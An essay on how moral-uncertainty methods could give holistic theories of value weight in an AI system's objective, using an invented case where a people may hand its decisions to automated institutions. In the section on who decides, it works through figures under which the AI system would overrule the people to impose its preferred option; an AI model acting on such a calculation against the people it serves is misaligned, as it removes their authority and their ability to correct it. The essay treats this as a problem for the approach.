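# Giving holistic value theories weight in an AI's objective through methods for moral uncertainty

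## Holistic value, moral uncertainty and the case used throughout

According to holistic theories in ethics, some wholes, such as civilizations, cultures or ecosystems, have value that is not a sum of what is good for their members. According to individualist theories, the value of an outcome depends only on how well individuals fare in it. Philosophers have debated the two views for more than a century, at first mainly about society and the state and later about nature too. The dispute matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because a designer who gives an AI system the objective of maximizing total individual welfare has sided with the individualists, perhaps without meaning to. One suggested remedy draws on the study of moral uncertainty, which concerns how to act when one does not know which moral theory is true. The designer assigns holistic theories a probability of being true and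 uses a general rule to determine how much they count.

### What the two kinds of theory claim

The Cambridge philosopher J. Ellis McTaggart gave one of the plainest statements of individualism in *The Individualism of Value* (1908). He held that only conscious beings and their states are good or bad in themselves, and that everything else is good or bad as a means. When people call one town more drunken than another, they are describing the total or average drunkenness of the inhabitants, not a state of the town itself. Talk of a good society works the same way. Even when two people love each other, McTaggart counted two goods, one in each person, and none in the relation between them. It follows that the states of two people can never be worth more together than the sum of what each is worth apart, which a holist denies.

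A theory can be individualist without ranking outcomes by total welfare. A theory that gives priority to the worst off, or one that ranks outcomes by average welfare, is also individualist, because its ranking depends only on how each individual fares.

The best-known holistic theory in ecology is the land ethic. In *The Land Ethic*, the American forester Aldo Leopold (1949) proposed extending the moral community to include soils, waters, plants and animals, and he asked for "respect for the community as such" in addition to respect for its members. On his view, right acts tend to keep this community of living things whole, stable and beautiful, and wrong acts tend to do the opposite. Part of his case was a complaint about economic arguments for conservation. He doubted that more than 5% of the 22,000 higher plants and animals native to Wisconsin had any economic use, and he found it painful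 to watch conservationists invent economic uses for the species they loved.

An individualist can accept much of that, because a marsh with no market price may still do people and animals good. Individualists and holists disagree about where the value comes from. Comstock's *Two Views of Animals in Environmental Ethics* illustrates this with a beaver. The individualist thinks the beaver matters because it can be happy and get what it wants, and that the pond matters because beavers and other creatures need it. To the holist, the beaver matters because of what it does for the pond and for everything upstream and downstream.

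The civilizational counterpart is a people's authorship of its own course. Many people think that a nation has a right to govern itself, and that this right belongs to the nation as a group and is not just a collection of individual rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* describes two ways to understand this claim. Miodrag Jovanović's reading is holistic. It grounds the right in what he calls value-collectivism, the view that a collective can have value independent of what it contributes to its members' well-being. Joseph Raz's reading is not holistic, because it grounds the right in the members' interests in self-government, which together are weighty enough to bind outsiders even though no single member's interest is.

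That difference is easy to miss because the most vivid examples fit both readings. In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, Lovett and Zuehl imagine that a reliable deity creates an algorithm that takes in current social conditions and produces perfectly just laws. They say a society as unjust as present ones would have strong reasons to replace its legislature with the algorithm, but would lose something important by doing so. Everyone is equally powerless under the algorithm, so the loss can't be one of equality. They conclude that citizens lose joint authorship of their political life, which is a good for each citizen who takes part in it. Lovett and Zuehl are therefore individualists in the present sense. A holist about self-authorship goes further and claims that a civilization that sets its own course is worth more than one that doesn't, even if none of its members is better off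 for it.

The main reason to believe in holistic value is that something of value seems to be lost in some cases where no individual is worse off. The philosopher G. E. Moore, whom McTaggart quotes at length, imagined two worlds that nobody would ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth, and thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. The example does not show that civilizations have value of their own, but it challenges the premise that rules this out, which is that only conscious beings and their states have value for their own sake. McTaggart admitted that his position depended entirely on this premise, and that if it were false there would be no reason to think of the good as specially individualistic.

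The main reason against holism is that a whole, such as a state, has no experiences, so there is nobody for whom its good is good. McTaggart thought worshipping the state was no more reasonable than worshipping a sewage pipe, which is also very useful as a means. The objection also reflects a practical fear. Comstock reports that the animal-rights philosopher Tom Regan accused holists of fascism because they seemed ready to sacrifice individuals whenever the good of the whole called for it. Comstock, who sides with the individualists, adds that holists often beg the question by arguing from a feeling that ecosystems matter. That complaint is fair, but it applies to both sides. McTaggart said he could give no argument for his view of the unseen world, any more than Moore could for the opposite view. Certainty either way therefore looks hard to justify.

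### Why a sum of welfare gives such goods no weight

Suppose an AI system ranks outcomes by total welfare. Write wᵢ(x) for how well person i fares in outcome x. With n people the objective is

W(x) = w₁(x) + w₂(x) + … + wₙ(x).

Suppose every person fares exactly as well in two outcomes, but the people govern themselves in only one of them. Every term is the same in both, so W is the same, and the objective gives self-government a weight of zero. The outcome without self-government would therefore score higher if one person had a slightly better lunch in it. Even a small weight on self-government would reverse that ranking if the good at stake were large enough.

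Such a system might still protect self-government for a time, because self-governing peoples may tend to live well. But it would protect self-government only as a means to welfare, and would stop as soon as something else produced more. Widening the definition of welfare does not help much. A designer persuaded by Lovett and Zuehl could count a share in political authorship as part of each citizen's welfare, and the sum would then include what citizens lose without it. The sum would still leave out any value that belongs to the civilization but to none of its members.

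The simplest way to correct an objective that omits the holistic good is to add a term for it and set the term's weight by hand. The system then acts as though the good were certainly real and worth exactly that much, although this is still disputed. Leaving the term out also takes a side in the dispute, because the system then acts as though the good were certainly not real.

### Credence and expected choice-worthiness

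Under the proposal, the designer gives each holistic theory a credence instead of writing any holistic good into the objective as certain. A method for moral uncertainty then turns the credences into decisions.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, introduce the subject with a woman called Alice who has £20. She can eat out, or she can pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice may know every relevant fact and still not know what she ought to do, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Three terms describe her position:

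- Her *credence* in a moral theory is the probability, from 0 to 1, that she gives to its being true.
- The *choice-worthiness* of an option, according to one theory, is the strength of the reasons for choosing it on that theory.
- The *expected choice-worthiness* of an option is the average of its choice-worthiness over all the theories, weighted by her credence in each.

As a formula, with C(Tᵢ) for the credence in theory Tᵢ and CWᵢ(A) for the choice-worthiness which that theory gives to option A,

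EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + …

and the rule is to choose an option for which this sum is largest.

One of the cases in MacAskill and colleagues shows the rule at work. Someone can seriously harm many people in order to prevent a slightly greater harm to others, or can leave things as they are. She has 0.51 credence in a theory on which doing harm is no worse than allowing it, so that leaving things alone is slightly wrong. Her other 0.49 goes to a theory on which doing harm is much worse, so that stepping in is gravely wrong. The book gives no figures for the wrongs; let a slight wrong be −1, a grave one −100, and a permissible act 0. Then

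- stepping in: 0.51 × 0 + 0.49 × (−100) = −49;
- leaving things alone: 0.51 × (−1) + 0.49 × 0 = −0.51.

She should leave things alone, although she thinks doing so is slightly more likely than not to be wrong. The less probable theory determines the choice because much more is at stake under that theory.

MacAskill and colleagues argue for averaging on the grounds that people already handle uncertainty about facts by weighing probabilities against stakes, and that nothing about moral questions calls for a different rule. We can weigh probabilities this way even though moral truths, if there are any, could not have been otherwise. The digits of π could not have been otherwise either, yet a person who has not worked out the thousandth digit should be willing to pay 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is a 7. The argument assumes that the two theories' numbers are on the same scale, which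 some philosophers think is impossible.

My Favourite Theory, the simplest rival, avoids that assumption. It tells the decision-maker to act on the theory in which she has the highest credence and disregard the rest. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, grant that it is easy to apply, but they prefer a moral parliament, an imagined assembly in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. My Favourite Theory is close to useless for giving holistic value weight. If any individualist theory has a higher credence, a holistic theory with a credence of 0.4 has no more influence than one with a credence of 0, and the AI system still maximizes welfare. A refined version by Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, which MacAskill and colleagues discuss, turns to the second-favourite theory when the favourite permits every option. That would let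 a minority view break ties, but exact ties in total welfare must be rare.

The rule is also sensitive to how we count theories. In an example from Newberry and Ord, a person is 90% sure of utilitarianism, the view that one should bring about the most welfare, but divides that credence evenly among ten variants. Each variant gets 9%, so her 10% credence in egoism makes egoism the favourite, and she may have to do something that she is 90% sure is wrong. A holistic theory could also become the favourite merely because its rivals were divided into more variants. Expected choice-worthiness avoids this problem because ten variants with a credence of 0.09 each, if they assign an option the same choice-worthiness, add as much to the sum as one theory with a credence of 0.9.

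### The Handover case

This report applies the methods to the same invented case. A self-governing people has an AI system that must recommend one of two options.

Under *Keep*, the people go on governing themselves and making the usual mistakes. Under *Hand over*, automated institutions take all the decisions that the people now take together. Each person's life then improves by 1% of a good life, and collective self-authorship ends permanently. The 1% is net of whatever each person loses by no longer having a say, including the citizen's good that Lovett and Zuehl describe. Any remaining reason to choose Keep must therefore rest on a value that belongs to the people as a whole.

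The system divides its credence between two theories. The *welfare theory* is individualist and adds up how well people fare, so it favours Hand over. The *self-authorship theory* is holistic and favours Keep. Let N be the number of people, p the credence in the self-authorship theory, and S the amount by which Keep is better than Hand over on that theory. Only differences between the options affect the choice, so we can set the value of each theory's worse option to zero.

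| | Welfare theory (credence 1 − p) | Self-authorship theory (credence p) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0 | S |
| Hand over | 0.01 × N | 0 |

The expected choice-worthiness of Keep is p × S, and that of Hand over is (1 − p) × 0.01 × N. Keep therefore wins when

S > ((1 − p) / p) × 0.01 × N.

In a community of 1,000 people, the gain from handing over is equal to 10 good lives. With a credence of 0.1 in the self-authorship theory, (1 − p) / p is 9, so expected choice-worthiness favours Keep if the end of self-authorship is worse than the loss of 90 good lives. My Favourite Theory recommends Hand over at this credence however large S is. If handing over brought no gain in welfare, the plain sum of welfare would be the same for both options, but expected choice-worthiness would favour Keep at any credence above zero in the self-authorship theory.

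MacAskill and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give away much of their income. They say that if at least ten times as much is at stake on Singer's view as on its denial, a credence of 0.1 is enough to make it inappropriate not to give. They get the factor of ten from a judgement about how much one would have to pay to save a drowning child, so both sides of their comparison concern gains and losses to individual people. There is no similar basis for setting S. The welfare theory has a unit, the good life, but the self-authorship theory as stated only ranks Keep above Hand over, which gives no number to multiply by p.

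## Turning a holistic view into a theory with a credence

The claim that a civilization is worth more when it sets its own course is too vague for any method for moral uncertainty to use. Every method needs a credence and at least some ranking of the options, and expected choice-worthiness also needs a measure of how much better one option is than another.

MacAskill and colleagues classify theories by how much information they give about how options compare. A theory with only a *preorder* may leave some pairs of options unranked. An *ordinal* theory ranks every option but gives no meaning to the size of the gaps between them. An *interval-scale* theory also fixes the ratios between gaps, so the step from A to B can be twice as large as the step from B to C. The unit is still arbitrary, because multiplying all the numbers that represent a theory by 1,000 represents it equally well.

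The Handover case needs a third option here, because two options have only one gap in value between them. Under *Share*, automated institutions make the more technical half of the people's collective decisions, so each person gains 0.8% of a good life, most of what handing over every decision would bring. In a community of 1,000, the total gain over Keep is 8 good lives under Share and 10 under Hand over.

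A holist can find Share's place on her scale by thinking about gambles. Suppose she can choose between Share for certain and a gamble that gives Keep with probability q and Hand over otherwise. If the two options are equally good on her theory when q is 0.5, Share lies halfway between Keep and Hand over. If they are equally good when q is 0.9, losing half the decisions is only a tenth as bad as losing all of them. This yields an interval scale for any theory whose ranking of gambles obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. MacAskill and colleagues warn that theories built to fit common-sense intuitions may violate those axioms, and many holists have never thought about gambles.

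### Four forms of the self-authorship theory

Let a(x) be the share of collective decisions that the people make themselves in outcome x, so a is 1 under Keep, 0.5 under Share and 0 under Hand over. Let W(x) be the gain in good lives compared with Keep. The self-authorship theory can take at least four forms, with the following results for the community of 1,000.

| Form | Value of outcome x | Keep | Share | Hand over |
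|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at one half | S if a(x) is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | S | S | 0 |
| Matter of degree | S × a(x) | S | S/2 | 0 |
| Hybrid | W(x) + k × a(x) | k | 8 + k/2 | 10 |
| Lexical priority | the pair (a(x), W(x)), with a compared first | (1, 0) | (0.5, 8) | (0, 10) |

The threshold form suits someone who thinks that a people either governs itself or doesn't, but its recommendations depend heavily on where the threshold is set. With a credence of 0.1 in the theory and S = 100, the expected choice-worthiness of Keep is 10, that of Share is 10 + 0.9 × 8 = 17.2, and that of Hand over is 9, so the AI system recommends Share. If the threshold is 0.51 instead, Share falls to 7.2 and the system recommends Keep. The form also protects poorly against gradual loss of self-government. If institutions take over 1% of decisions at a time, a threshold at one half assigns no loss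 to the first fifty steps, the whole loss to the fifty-first, and none to the rest.

When authorship is a matter of degree, each of those steps reduces value by S/100. At the same credence and S, Share scores 5 + 7.2 = 12.2 and wins. Keep would win only if S were above 144. The difficulty is measuring a, because a people that writes its own constitution and delegates everything else may be more self-governing than one that votes on every road but never on the constitution.

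The hybrid is probably closest to what most holists believe, since few of them think that welfare doesn't matter. It does not automatically favour Keep. In this community it ranks Keep above Hand over only if k is more than 10 good lives, and for any k between 4 and 16 it ranks Share first. It also combines with the welfare theory in an unusually simple way:

p × (W + k × a) + (1 − p) × W = W + p × k × a.

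The calculation assumes that a good life counts the same on both theories, which is natural because they agree about welfare and disagree only about authorship. A designer who gives the hybrid a credence of 0.1 therefore gets the same recommendations as one who hard-codes a term for authorship with a weight of 0.1 × k. Unlike the hard-coded weight, the credence can change when someone produces a better argument. The size of k is a separate problem.

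On the lexical form, any loss of authorship outweighs any gain in welfare, whether the community has 1,000 people or ten billion, and welfare only breaks ties. Gambles cannot put such a theory on an ordinary scale. A gamble between Keep and Hand over is worse than a certainty of Keep with one fewer good life if it includes any chance of Hand over, and better if it includes none, since it is then just Keep. No value of q makes the two equal, so there is no finite S to put into the formula, and an infinite S would let the theory dominate at any credence. Someone who finds this extreme could give lexical priority only to a minimum share of decisions and treat the rest as a matter of degree.

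### Views that only rank the options

Many holists would decline to give any of these numbers. Leopold's formula, read literally, classifies acts only as right or wrong, without degrees. A pluralist might think that authorship and welfare both matter but that there is no exchange rate between them. On her view, one option is better than another only if it is at least as good on both counts and better on one, and none of the three options in the table above is better than any other.

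MacAskill and colleagues propose the Borda rule, from voting theory, for theories that rank every option without measuring how much better one is than another. An option's score on each theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The decision-maker multiplies each score by her credence in the theory, adds the results, and chooses the option with the highest total.

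With only Keep and Hand over as options, the scores are +1 and −1, so Keep wins exactly when the credence in theories that favour it exceeds 0.5. A holistic theory with a credence of 0.1 then has no effect. Adding Share does not help, because the two theories rank the three options in opposite orders. Share scores zero on both, so the option that the more probable theory ranks first still wins. MacAskill and colleagues consider a case of this kind in which credence is split evenly. They accept that all three options are then equally appropriate, even though the middle one may seem a reasonable compromise, because preferring it would amount to a risk aversion that they do not build into their rule elsewhere.

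Other additions to the menu do matter. Suppose the credences are 0.6 in the welfare theory and 0.4 in the self-authorship theory, so that Hand over wins when Keep is the only alternative. Now add *Botch*, under which the people lose half of their decisions and their welfare also falls.

| | Welfare theory (0.6) | Self-authorship theory (0.4) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0 | +2 | 0.8 |
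| Botch | −2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Hand over | +2 | −2 | 0.4 |

Keep now wins, although nobody would choose Botch on either theory. With m such options, Keep beats Hand over when the credence in self-authorship is above 1/(m + 2), so with nine of them a credence of 0.1 is enough. Whoever lists the options can therefore determine whether Keep or Hand over wins.

MacAskill and colleagues deal with part of this by giving each option a size, so that nine versions of Botch together have the size of one and the threshold stays at one third. They tentatively accept the remaining dependence on the menu. Scoring options against every conceivable option would remove it, but nobody would then know an option's score. They keep the Borda rule partly because, under it, becoming more confident in a theory never makes the recommended option worse by that theory's own ranking. This can happen under rules that always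 pick the option that wins all its head-to-head contests, when there is one.

### Combining theories that differ in structure

The welfare theory assigns numerical values to outcomes, while a purely ordinal holism only ranks them, so a system with credence in both has to combine theories with different structures. In *Vive la Différence?*, Tarsney gives the fullest treatment of this problem, which he calls structural diversity. He considers adding structure to the sparser theory, removing structure from the richer one, or combining similar theories first and then combining the results.

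Turning a ranking into Borda scores adds structure, and so does choosing an S for a holist who offered only a ranking. Tarsney objects that this means making things up, since infinitely many sets of numbers fit the same ranking. He gives the charge of arbitrariness little weight, because people can find some justification for almost any choice of numbers. His main objections are that the Borda rule is too sensitive to irrelevant options, as with Botch, and that nobody has a principled way to assign the sizes meant to reduce that sensitivity.

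Reducing every theory to a ranking of options harms a holistic theory with high stakes. In Tarsney's example, Alice has a credence of 0.49 in hedonism, on which only pleasant and unpleasant experience counts, and 0.49 in a pluralist theory on which aesthetic value counts too. The last 0.02 goes to a theory that only ranks options. One of her two options is better by 1 on hedonism and worse by 100 on the pluralist theory. The ranking theory also places that option first, so if she ignores the sizes of these differences, she must choose it, by a credence of 0.51 to 0.49. The pluralist theory stands to hedonism much as the hybrid stands to the welfare theory, so a designer who keeps only the rankings removes the hybrid's best chance of affecting what the AI does.

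Tarsney tentatively prefers to work in two stages. The decision-maker groups theories that call for the same method, combines each group by that method, and then treats each group's result as one theory in a final round that uses only the structure all theories share. MacAskill and colleagues had already rejected a procedure of this type, and their counterexample fits the Handover case. Suppose a holistic theory that only ranks Keep above Hand over has 4/9 of the credence, a holistic theory on which Keep is better by 20 has 2/9, and the welfare theory, on which Hand over is better by 20, has 3/9. The system first combines the two theories with numbers. Together they favour Hand over, since the stakes are equal and 3/9 outweighs 2/9, and they enter the final round as one theory with 5/9 of the credence, which outweighs the remaining 4/9. The system therefore recommends Hand over although two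 thirds of its credence is in theories that favour Keep. If it dropped the second holistic theory, Keep would win with 4/7 of the remaining credence.

This is a bad result for anyone who wants to give holism weight. But it is less decisive against the two-stage view than it seems, because the rival procedure of MacAskill and colleagues has the same problem. That procedure puts Borda scores and numerical theories on one scale in a single step, and Tarsney points out that it can also penalize a theory for becoming more probable when we are uncertain about the facts as well as about morality. So no rule for mixing rankings with numbers is free of serious faults, and designers will feel pressure to give every holistic theory a number, even if holists haven't offered one.

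### Where a credence could come from

The credence matters as much as the form. In the original case without Share, S has to exceed 990 good lives at a credence of 0.01, 90 at 0.1, and about 23 at 0.3. Informed people could defend any of these credences.

Intermediate probabilities for moral claims may not make sense, and Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, counts this among the most serious objections to treating moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. The probability of holism can't be estimated from a record of past cases, as a coin's chance of landing heads can be from past tosses. A credence can still express how confident someone is after hearing the arguments, and MacAskill and colleagues do not think it has to be precise. They leave open whether the relevant credences are the ones a person has or the ones her evidence supports. If an AI system used the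 first kind, its decisions would depend on the opinions of its designers or of the system itself. The second kind is more attractive, but someone still has to judge what the evidence supports. Moore's unseen beautiful world and McTaggart's point that a state has no experiences are both relevant to that judgment, but no rule converts them into a credence such as 0.05 or 0.3.

A designer who wants a less personal credence could look to the opinions of philosophers. The PhilPapers surveys have asked professional philosophers to choose among communitarianism, egalitarianism and libertarianism, but communitarianism is a poor proxy for holism. Many people think communities matter a great deal because of what they do for their members, as Raz does about self-government, and these people are individualists in the relevant sense. Even a well-designed question would leave S unknown and would measure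 only the share of philosophers who accept a view. Treating that share as the probability that the view is true requires strong assumptions about how reliable and independent their judgements are.

Researchers could ask members of the public whether a society that governs itself is better than one that does not, if everyone fares equally well in both. Respondents may not accept that everyone fares equally well, and may imagine that the people without self-government are unhappy. There is a special reason to ask the people the decision affects, because consulting them respects their authorship of their own society. But their answers show how much they want to govern themselves, not how likely it is that their civilization has value of its own.

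Designers could also assign credences to narrower normative hypotheses instead of whole theories, as Jennifer Rose Carr proposes. In the Handover case, one such hypothesis might be that losing self-authorship is worse than losing 50 good lives. This suits people who have views about cases but not about theories. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, a reply to Carr, objects that comparisons of value need justification whether or not theories are involved, so the figure of 50 good lives needs as much defence as S did. But it also argues that her method can still work in practice.

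### One theory or ten variants

"Holism" covers many theories, so it has the same problem under My Favourite Theory as the ten versions of utilitarianism that lost to egoism. A single holistic theory with a credence of 0.6 beats a welfare theory with 0.4, but if that 0.6 is split evenly among ten variants, each has only 0.06 and the welfare theory wins.

Gustafsson and Torpman count two theories as versions of one theory only if the decision-maker is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this splits theories very finely. Someone with a credence of 0.98 spread evenly over 98 versions of the view that the worst off have priority, and 0.02 in utilitarianism, would have to follow utilitarianism, because each version would get only 0.01. Holism has the same problem, because versions with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.51 differ over Share and so count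 as separate theories.

One alternative is to choose the option most likely to be right. MacAskill and colleagues call this rule My Favourite Option. It avoids the difficulty because all ten variants prefer Keep to Hand over and their credences add up to 0.6. The Borda rule avoids it for the same reason. But if its total credence were 0.4, holism would lose under both rules in a choice between Keep and Hand over.

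Dividing a theory's credence among variants can change expected choice-worthiness only if the variants differ in more than name. Suppose holism has a credence of 0.1 and S = 50. Keep then scores 5 and loses to Hand over, which scores 9. If the same credence is divided equally among ten variants, nine with S = 50 and one with S = 1,000, Keep scores 4.5 + 10 = 14.5 and wins. The one extreme variant supplies more than two thirds of that total, and a designer who adds variants for completeness is likely to include some like it. She also has to settle the total credence in holism before dividing it. If she lists ten holistic theories beside one welfare theory and gives all eleven equal credence, holism gets 10/11 merely because she listed more holistic theories.

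### Whether uncertainty alone gives wholes some weight

One argument would make many of these choices unimportant. MacAskill and colleagues observe that on some theories only welfare has value, while on others things such as great works of art or a well-preserved natural environment have value too. They claim that these goods are not bad in themselves on any reasonable theory. Someone unsure between the two groups of theories therefore has some reason to promote the non-welfare goods and no reason of the same kind against it. The argument requires only that their credence in the second group be above zero.

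Sebo, in *Are individuals or ecological wholes what matter?*, reaches a related conclusion about moral standing, which something has when it matters for its own sake. If we are unsure whether sentience, agency or ecological integrity is enough for moral standing, perhaps we should treat each of them as enough. An individualist and an ecocentrist, who takes ecological wholes as primary, could then agree that animals and ecosystems both merit consideration, while still disagreeing about which has priority. Sebo separates this from the weaker claim that it is often more useful to reason about a nation or an ecosystem than about each member, which individualists can accept without any moral uncertainty. An AI system that constantly discusses the future of civilizations may do so only because it is useful, and may give civilizations no value of their own.

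The argument works best when nobody loses anything by preserving a whole, as would be the case if handing over brought no gain in welfare. In the actual case, handing over brings 10 good lives, and the argument shows only that self-authorship counts against it. A value can receive consideration, in Sebo's sense, and still be outweighed in every case. Whether self-authorship outweighs the 10 lives depends on p and S, which the argument was supposed to let us ignore.

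Cases where nothing is given up are also rarer than they look. MacAskill and colleagues make this point against a parallel argument for vegetarianism, which assumes that being vegetarian carries no moral risk. If a strict vegetarian diet costs an extra $1.53 a week, it costs about $3,200 more over forty years, which is the amount they assume would save a life in a poor country. A people that governs itself likewise uses time and money on assemblies, elections and mistakes. Even if its own members are no worse off, those resources could have helped somebody else.

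The claim that no reasonable theory disvalues such goods is plausible for paintings but less so for civilizations. Someone could reasonably think that the survival of a caste society is bad in itself, apart from the suffering it causes. Holistic theories can also oppose each other, since what extends a civilization's control over its future may damage the ecosystem it lives in. If the system has a credence of 0.05 in a theory on which preserving some whole is good and 0.02 in one on which it is equally bad, the net weight in favour of preserving it is only 0.03, which a small change in credences could eliminate. The argument supports a presumption in favour of holistic goods when little else is at stake, but it cannot justify a large sacrifice for them.

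### The objection that no AI can secure self-authorship by deciding

Self-authorship raises a difficulty that ecosystems and works of art do not, because it concerns who decides. If an AI system calculates that the people should go on governing themselves and ensures that they do, the system has made the most important decision about their future. If citizens lose something when Lovett and Zuehl's algorithm writes their laws, they presumably lose it even when the algorithm writes a law that keeps them in charge.

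A consequence-based theory can answer by counting how a decision is made as part of the outcome. Let D be the value, on the self-authorship theory, of the people making this choice themselves, and let S now be the value of their continuing to govern.

| | Self-authorship theory | Welfare theory |
|---|---|---|
| The people choose Keep | S + D | 0 |
| The AI system imposes Keep | S | 0 |
| The people choose Hand over | D | 10 |
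| The AI system imposes Hand over | 0 | 10 |

On the self-authorship theory, it is better for people to choose the option they prefer, whatever it is, than for the system to impose it. An adviser that leaves the choice to them therefore rightly scores higher than a ruler that makes the same choice.

The reply works less well when the people would choose to hand over. With a credence of 0.1, S = 200 and D = 50, imposing Keep has an expected choice-worthiness of 20, while letting the people decide has 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. The system would therefore overrule the people to preserve their self-government, and would defer to them only if D were above 110. The S in the second row does seem too high, since a people kept in office against its will isn't governing itself. But correcting it requires someone to put a value on self-government that depends on the system's permission, and that would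 again be the designer.

The reply also leaves the system's authority over the people unaddressed. Even when the system defers, it does so only because the sum favours deferring, and with some other credences it would have taken over. The people's authority then depends on a calculation they do not control. A defender of self-authorship may conclude that it is a limit on what anyone else may do to a people, rather than a quantity to promote. Such a view only sorts options into permissible and impermissible, which is the barest structure Tarsney describes, so it supplies no value to multiply by its credence when calculating expected choice-worthiness. Under My Favourite Option, the limit would hold against the welfare theory only if the system thought the limit was more likely than not to be real.

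## Comparing the stakes of holistic and individualist theories

Expected choice-worthiness adds numbers from different theories, so the numbers must be in the same unit. An interval-scale theory doesn't provide a unit that other theories share. A holist with such a theory can hold that losing all of a people's collective decisions is twice as bad as losing half of them, but have no view on how either loss compares with the loss of a good life on the welfare theory. Philosophers call the difficulty of finding a common unit the problem of intertheoretic comparisons.

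Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show how much depends on the unit. They imagine someone who compares two populations and gives a credence of 0.5 each to the Total View, on which a population's value is the sum of its members' well-being, and the Average View, on which it is their average well-being.

| | People | Average well-being | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
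| A | 4 | 50 | 200 |
| B | 16 | 25 | 400 |

On these figures B is better by 0.5 × (400 − 200) + 0.5 × (25 − 50) = 87.5. But the unit of the Average View is arbitrary, so 50 million and 25 million represent that view just as well as 50 and 25. With those numbers A is better by almost 12.5 million. Multiplying the averages by anything above 8 reverses the result.

The same thing happens in the Handover case. A holist who holds only that Keep is better than Hand over could assign them 1 and 0, or 1,000 and 0. In the community of 1,000, with a credence of 0.1 in her theory, Keep scores 0.1 with the first pair of numbers and 100 with the second, while Hand over scores 9 either way.

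### The sceptics' case

James Hudson and Edward Gracely claimed that there are no true comparisons of this kind, and John Broome that there are almost none. MacAskill and colleagues set out the most general argument for scepticism. The way a theory ranks gambles seems to be what makes one gap in value larger than another within that theory. But a ranking of gambles doesn't fix a unit of value, so if a theory consists of nothing more than its ranking, nothing could make it true that a gap on one theory is larger than a gap on another.

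Hudson and Gracely also argued that a moral theory isn't meant to guide people who don't believe it. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, replies that a moral theory belongs to a larger worldview, which may include principles for people who are unsure. A utilitarian can believe both that the best act is the one that produces the most happiness and that everyone should maximize expected choice-worthiness, and the second belief covers people who doubt the first. This shows that a believer in the welfare theory can have advice for people who are uncertain, but it doesn't give her a unit in which to state that advice.

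Brian Hedden considers an agent who could raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion by halving average happiness. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, she should do it unless she is more than 99.9999999916% confident in the Average View. Hedden calls this crazy and adds that no other ratio between the two units would help, because changing the ratio only changes the population size at which one view starts to dominate the other.

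MacAskill and colleagues answer with an example from physics. Before the first atomic test, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the blast would ignite the atmosphere. However unlikely, that possibility would have dominated any calculation of whether to go ahead, but nobody would infer that the destruction of the planet must be less bad than it seems. An unwelcome result therefore does not show that the comparison behind it is false. It might instead show that maximizing an expectation is the wrong way to decide, which would be a problem for a designer who planned to rely on that method.

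People also often make such comparisons. We understand the claim that James thinks extramarital sex is a minor wrong while Jane thinks it is an abomination. A sceptic can say that this only reports where each person ranks the act among wrongs. MacAskill and colleagues reply that we also find it sensible for someone unsure about animal rights to avoid factory-farmed chicken because eating it would be much worse if animals have rights, and ranks alone would not support that reasoning. We can equally understand the claim that ending self-government is far worse if a civilization's self-authorship has value of its own. So the sceptics have not shown that comparisons with holism are impossible, but a designer cannot work out from "far worse" alone whether to write 50 or 5,000.

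### Matching theories where their contents agree

The content-based approach compares two theories by assigning the same value on each to something that both value. MacAskill's *Normative Uncertainty* (2014) describes a doctor with one vial of a drug and three patients, a man and two chimpanzees. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare has no moral value and that it has the same value as human welfare. If she splits the drug, the man is 99% cured and each chimpanzee 50% cured, which is worth 99 on one view and 199 on the other, an average of 149. Giving the whole vial to the man or to the chimpanzees would average no more than 100, so she should split it. The calculation is possible because curing the man is worth the same on both views.

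The hybrid form of the self-authorship theory, W + k × a, is related to the welfare theory in the same way. If two outcomes have the same a and differ by 10 good lives, they differ in value by 10 on both theories, which sets a common scale for the two.

Tarsney's version of the approach adds the useful condition that the two theories share an explanation of why something is valuable, as well as the claim that it is. In his example, hedonism and a theory that also values beauty give the same explanation of why pleasure is valuable. A holist who thinks individual welfare matters because people are parts of a flourishing civilization values welfare for a different reason than the welfare theorist does, so the assumption that a good life has the same value on both views would need a separate defence.

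The match also fails if welfare and self-authorship interact. Suppose a holistic theory counts each good life twice as much in a self-governing society. If we match this theory to the welfare theory using societies without self-government, one unit of its value equals one good life, but if we use self-governing societies, it equals half a good life. Only a hybrid that adds the two goods gives a single answer.

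Even then, agreement about welfare cannot determine k, the number of good lives that self-authorship is worth if the hybrid is true, because the welfare theory gives self-authorship no value.

### Uncertainty about the exchange rate

A designer who doesn't know k can spread her credence over several values. Suppose she thinks that, if the hybrid is true, k is probably 1 good life, possibly 100, and just possibly 10,000.

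| k, in good lives | Credence, given the hybrid | Contribution to the expected k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 |

The expected k is 109.9, and about 91% of it comes from the value she gives 1% credence. If her credence in the hybrid itself is 0.1, Keep scores 10.99 in the community of 1,000 and Hand over scores 10, so the AI system recommends Keep. That recommendation depends on a version of holism in which her overall credence is 0.001. If she moved the 1% to k = 1, Keep would score about 1 and lose badly to Hand over.

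The result also depends on details that nobody could defend. If the largest value were 9,000 instead of 10,000, the expected k would be 99.9, Keep would score 9.99, and Hand over would win. If she added a fourth value of 1,000,000 with a credence of 0.001, it would contribute 1,000 and outweigh all the others together. Each value is a hundred times the one before, so credence has to fall by more than a factor of a hundred at each step to stop the largest values from dominating. People who assign credences by intuition are unlikely to make them fall so steeply.

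The average also depends on which value we hold fixed. Suppose the three versions of the hybrid agree about the value of self-authorship but disagree about the value of a good life, which is worth 1, 0.01 or 0.0001 times as much. Each version has the same exchange rate as before. But a good life is now worth, on average, about 0.9 times as much as self-authorship, so self-authorship is worth about 1.1 good lives instead of 109.9.

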